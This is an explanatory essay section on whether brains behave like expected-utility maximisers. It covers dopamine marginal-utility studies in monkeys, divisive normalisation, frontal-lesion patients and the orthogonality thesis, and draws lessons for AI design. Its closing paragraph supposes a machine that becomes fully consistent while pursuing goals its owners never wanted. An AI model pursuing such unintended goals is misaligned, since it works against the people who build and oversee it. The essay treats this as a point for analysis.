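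## What the findings imply for utility-maximising designs

Instead of training a machine with reward, a designer could give it an explicit utility function. For each available action, the machine would multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. It would then take the action with the highest total. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI assume that capable machines will behave roughly like this even if nobody gives them a utility function. The brain is a useful test of that assumption because it is generally intelligent and had no designer to give it one.

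### What it takes to have a utility function

If an agent's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, an observer can work out its utilities from its choices. Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea and tea to water. Because it can compare any two outcomes and its preferences do not run in a circle, the drinks form a single order. The observer gives coffee a utility of 1 and water a utility of 0, then offers the agent either tea or a gamble between coffee and water. Because small enough changes in probability never reverse a preference, some chance of coffee must make the gamble exactly as good as tea. If that chance is 60%, tea has a utility of 0.6.

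The fourth axiom, about mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, lets the observer replace tea in any gamble with a 60% chance of coffee and a 40% chance of water. A coin toss between tea and water is then worth 0.3, so the agent should prefer a 40% chance of coffee and a 60% chance of water, which is worth 0.4. If it doesn't, no utility function over the three drinks describes its choices. The zero point and the units are arbitrary, so utilities of 15, 11 and 5 for coffee, tea and water would predict the same choices as 1, 0.6 and 0.

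A reward signal trains an agent but does not by itself determine which gambles the trained agent will accept, so it is not a utility function. A value signal is not a utility function either. Julia Haas's guide for philosophers, *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which has a high value because it leads to coffee but is probably not rewarding in itself. An agent that wanted whatever had a high value might be content to keep grinding beans.

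Value also depends on what the agent will do. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Zhu, 2026) points out that a critic assigns value to a situation according to the rewards a person actually goes on to collect, however poorly the person acts. If a child cannot open a biscuit tin, a well-trained critic gives the tin a value near zero, even though the child would choose a biscuit over almost anything else.

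### Dopamine and the slope of utility

Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014), in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, measured the utility of juice for two monkeys and compared it with the firing of their dopamine neurons. The monkeys chose between a guaranteed amount of juice and a gamble with an equal chance of two amounts. On one day, a monkey was indifferent between a guaranteed 0.76 millilitres and a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 millilitres. If 0.1 has a utility of 0 and 1.2 has a utility of 1, then 0.76 has a utility of 0.5. The team then used 0.76 as an outcome in two new gambles to find the amounts with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, and continued this way until it could draw a smooth utility curve.

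For both monkeys, the utility curve grew steeper over small amounts of juice, was straight over medium ones and flattened over large ones. A steepening curve makes a gamble attractive because the possible gain in utility is larger than the possible loss, and a flattening curve does the reverse. As expected, the monkeys sought risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were large. The curves also predicted how the monkeys valued 12 gambles that the team had not used to draw them.

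The team then recorded 83 dopamine neurons while the monkeys received gambles without having to choose. In each of three gambles, the better outcome exceeded the average by 0.15 millilitres. If dopamine neurons measured surprise in millilitres, they should have responded equally to all three.

| Gamble (millilitres) | Better outcome minus average | Slope of the utility curve | Size of the dopamine response to the better outcome |
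|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.4 | +0.15 | Shallow | 0.7 |
| 0.5 or 0.8 | +0.15 | Steep | 1.4 |
| 0.9 or 1.2 | +0.15 | Shallow | 0.6 |

The last column compares each response with the neurons' baseline activity. The neurons responded about twice as strongly where the curve was steep, so their responses followed marginal utility, the extra utility that a little more juice brings. In another 37 neurons, responses to up to 12 different amounts of unexpected juice closely followed the whole curve, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.97 in the two monkeys.

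Stauffer and colleagues inferred the monkeys' utility curve from their choices between gambles, then found the same shape in dopamine responses to juice given without a choice. This is better evidence for utility in the brain than a neuron that merely fires more for more juice. When the researchers fed the recorded responses into a temporal-difference model, it learned a higher value for a gamble between 0.1 and 1.2 millilitres than for one between 0.5 and 0.8, although both average 0.65. The monkeys also preferred the first gamble. Other brain regions could therefore learn utilities from dopamine signals, but the researchers note that their data cannot show that utility originates in dopamine neurons.

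When the worse outcome came, however, the dip in firing across the population of neurons did not match the slope of the utility curve. The neurons may have had too little room to fire less for the relation to show, or losses may have a separate utility curve. The curve also covers only one good, over a range of about a millilitre, at a single probability. An animal can have a consistent utility for juice without having one for everything it might pursue.

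### Choices that depend on the other options

Stauffer and colleagues used a probability of 50% because people distort it least. At other probabilities, people often violate the fourth axiom. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 that most people preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but also preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first pair with a 75% chance of winning nothing mixed into each option. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice requires 3,000 to have more than 0.8 times the utility of 4,000, and the second requires it to have less.

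A second inconsistency is that people's choice between two options can depend on a third. Someone with a fixed utility function who prefers white wine to red should still do so when the waiter mentions rosé. *How does value distract?*, by Summerfield and Dumbalska, uses this example to describe experiments in which an option that people did not want, or could not have, reversed their choice between two others.

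One proposed cause is divisive normalisation, a computation that neuroscientists have found in many sensory circuits. A neuron's response to an option is its value divided by a constant plus the sum of all the values on offer:

response to A = value of A ÷ (constant + value of A + value of B + …)

If two options are worth 10 and 9 and the constant is 1, the responses are 10 ÷ 20 and 9 ÷ 20, which differ by 0.05. A third option worth 8 raises the divisor to 28 and cuts the difference to about 0.036. The best option still produces the largest response, so without noise the brain would still choose it. But neurons are noisy, and if each response varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05, the second-best option will seem better than the best about 24% of the time with two options and about 31% with three.

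Neurons show some evidence of this computation. *Reward-value based gain control* (Louie, Grattan and Glimcher, 2011) found that neurons in the monkey parietal area LIP signal the value of an eye movement relative to the alternatives. *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex* reports that the activity of neurons there fit the formula when monkeys chose freely between two lotteries, but fit it poorly when only one option could give a reward.

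In *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013) tested the formula's prediction about behaviour by having people and monkeys choose among three rewards of differing value. As the value of the worst option rose, both species became less likely to choose the best option over the second best, as predicted.

Summerfield and Dumbalska describe a largely unsuccessful attempt by Sebastian Gluth and colleagues to replicate the human result in more than 100 people. Gluth's team preregistered their plan and checked their code with the original team. The value of the third option did not affect which of the other two options people chose. It did slow their responses, and eye tracking showed that people looked longer at a valuable third option. Distraction might therefore explain some of the original effect, but it would not explain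 the monkeys' behaviour, because they responded about ten times faster than the people and showed a larger effect.

The original researchers disputed the failure in a reply titled *Divisive normalization does influence decisions with multiple alternatives* (Webb, Glimcher and Louie, 2020). A later paper, *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making*, notes little consensus on whether a valuable third option makes choices worse or better. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* concludes that the formula poorly describes how people represent values learned from experience.

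The monkeys' utility curves are also evidence against a scale that always adjusts to the rewards on offer. When Stauffer and colleagues repeated their measurements with no more than 0.5 millilitres of juice, they found only the first, steepening part of the curve, as expected if each amount has a fixed utility. A scale that adjusted would have squeezed the full curve into the smaller range.

It is well established that people's choices depend on the other options, but much less certain that divisive normalisation is the reason. Even if it is, the brain may still have a stable ranking of outcomes and read it with error. Glimcher (2022) argues along these lines that inconsistent choices are a by-product of an efficient code. Spikes use energy, and normalisation conveys nearly as much information about value as a given number of spikes can carry. On this view, the brain does optimise something,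 but it takes into account the energy that precision requires.

### Goals from many parts, behaviour from one function

Verschure and colleagues' more basic objection to a single utility function concerns how goals form. In their theory, a goal begins as the relief of a bodily need. Through learning, it comes to include the sights, places and actions that accompanied the relief, until the animal treats a whole remembered situation as the end of a sequence of behaviour. When the animal chooses, it weighs what it perceives, which remembered sequence it is already following, how many steps remain to the goal, and how much value it expects. An animal halfway along a route to one food may therefore continue past another food it would have chosen at the start.

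The theory's biological basis is incomplete, because neuroscientists do not know how the brain prioritises hunger, thirst and exhaustion when an animal experiences all three at once. The strength of each need matters, and so does the animal's chance of meeting it in its current surroundings.

A utility function describes choices, regardless of the anatomy that produces them. For example, an animal could have a hunger system and a thirst system that each predict how much relief would follow from controlling the body. If the system with the higher prediction always takes control, the animal behaves as if it maximised expected relief, even though neither system has information about the other's need. Keramati and Gutkin's theory shows that preferences can change after a meal and still fit this description.

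The reply works only if the parts combine in the right way. Suppose three systems, one each for taste, safety and effort, each rank three feeding sites, and the animal goes wherever two of the three systems prefer.

| System | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | A | B | C |
| Safety | B | C | A |
| Effort | C | A | B |

Two systems prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each system is consistent, but the animal's preferences are circular, so no utility function over the sites fits them. If the animal were at A, it would give up a little food to move to C, then more to move to B, and then more to return to A, where it would have less food than when it started.

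Choices that seem to contradict a utility function can still be made to fit one by describing outcomes more finely, so that "A instead of B" and "A instead of C" count as different outcomes. But a function that treats every choice as a new outcome fits any behaviour, so it can't predict what will be chosen next. It is more useful to test whether a function over a short list of outcomes predicts new choices. Such a function did so for two monkeys and small amounts of juice, but nobody has shown this for the whole range of things that an animal or a person pursues.

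### Do goals and intelligence come apart?

In AI safety, the orthogonality thesis is the claim that a machine could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. If it holds, a more capable machine will not automatically have better aims. Whether it also holds for brains is an open question, and brain injuries are one source of evidence.

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR, an accountant who had lost much of his lower and inner frontal cortex in an operation for a tumour. His scores on intelligence tests remained well above average, but he lost a series of jobs, went bankrupt after investing his savings in a venture others had warned him against, and could spend hours comparing restaurants without choosing one. In later tests with imaginary social problems, he could list good courses of action and foresee their results.

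Antoine Bechara and colleagues studied this problem in the laboratory in 1994 with a card game. Two of the decks pay 100 dollars per card but carry occasional penalties totalling 1,250 dollars per ten cards, for a net loss of 250. The other two pay 50 dollars per card with penalties totalling 250 per ten cards, for a net gain of 250. Healthy people gradually move to the second pair of decks. Patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal cortex, the region EVR had lost, kept returning to the first pair.

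Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) offered a simpler explanation for this result. The bad decks start with a run of gains, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When the researchers reordered the cards so the penalties came early, the patients chose about as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have had trouble reversing a learned preference rather than weighing future losses.

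Nathalie Camille and colleagues (2011) tested utility maximisation more directly. People chose between bundles of goods at different prices and budgets, and the researchers checked whether a single ranking of the bundles could explain all of a person's choices. Patients with ventromedial damage made contradictory choices more often than healthy people did. The ventromedial region thus helps people to choose as if they maximised a single utility function, and someone can lose part of that consistency while still doing well on intelligence tests.

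These cases show that people can do well on intelligence tests and still make poor choices. This is a weaker claim than the orthogonality thesis, because the patients did not acquire strange new goals. EVR still wanted a job and a solvent business, but failed to act accordingly. In an intelligence test, the examiner also supplies the goal by setting each problem. If intelligence includes managing one's affairs over months, EVR's intelligence was not preserved.

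Most of the patients also grew up with an intact brain, so motivation might be necessary for acquiring intelligence but not for keeping it. Steven Anderson and colleagues (1999) described two adults who had suffered frontal damage before the age of 16 months but had normal basic cognitive abilities. Two cases are weak evidence, and both people still had the hypothalamus, the dopamine neurons and the other parts of the brain that make a child want things.

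Parkinson's drugs that mimic dopamine come closer to changing a goal. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop or eat compulsively. In a survey of 3,090 patients, Daniel Weintraub and colleagues (2010) found such problems in 17% of those taking these drugs and 7% of the others. A person can evidently start to pursue something new without becoming noticeably more or less intelligent. But gambling is a common human pleasure, so these cases show only that the weights on familiar goals can shift, not that a human brain could pursue any goal equally cleverly.

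### Copying a human utility function

Zhu explains why brain recordings are not enough for a designer who wants to measure a person's utility function and give it to a machine, rather than invent one. In one model of addiction, a smoker acts on a weighted mixture of long-run and short-run utility, and seeing a cigarette lowers the weight on the long run. Suppose smoking has a long-run utility of −5 and a short-run utility of +3. With a weight of 0.6 on the long run, the total is −1.8 and the person abstains. If the weight falls to 0.2, the total is +1.4 and the person smokes.

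Recordings could help to show that the weight fell at that moment, but not which total the machine should maximise, because that depends on what counts as good for the person. A machine that maximised the utility behind every choice would give the person the cigarette. Zhu extends the point to artificial agents, whose internal reward signals are quantities in a computation and do not measure anyone's welfare.

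### From brains to machines

People write proofs, run companies and raise children even though their choices violate the axioms of expected utility theory and their preferences change with the options on offer. They are therefore a counterexample to the claim that general intelligence requires a fixed, explicit utility function, and they show designers that a capable system can exist without one.

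The counterexample does not show that capable machines will lack a utility function. A programmer can write one into a planner, which evolution had no way to do. If Glimcher is right that human inconsistency comes partly from the energy that precise signals require, that cause will not apply to many machines. A computer that stores 10 and 9 as numbers can tell them apart just as well when the list also includes an 8.

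Competition could also make machines more consistent over time. A trading program that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would lose money whenever another trader exploited the cycle, and its owners would correct or replace it. This pressure removes only the inconsistencies that somebody exploits, and it does not favour any particular goal, so a program can become perfectly consistent while pursuing something its owners never wanted.
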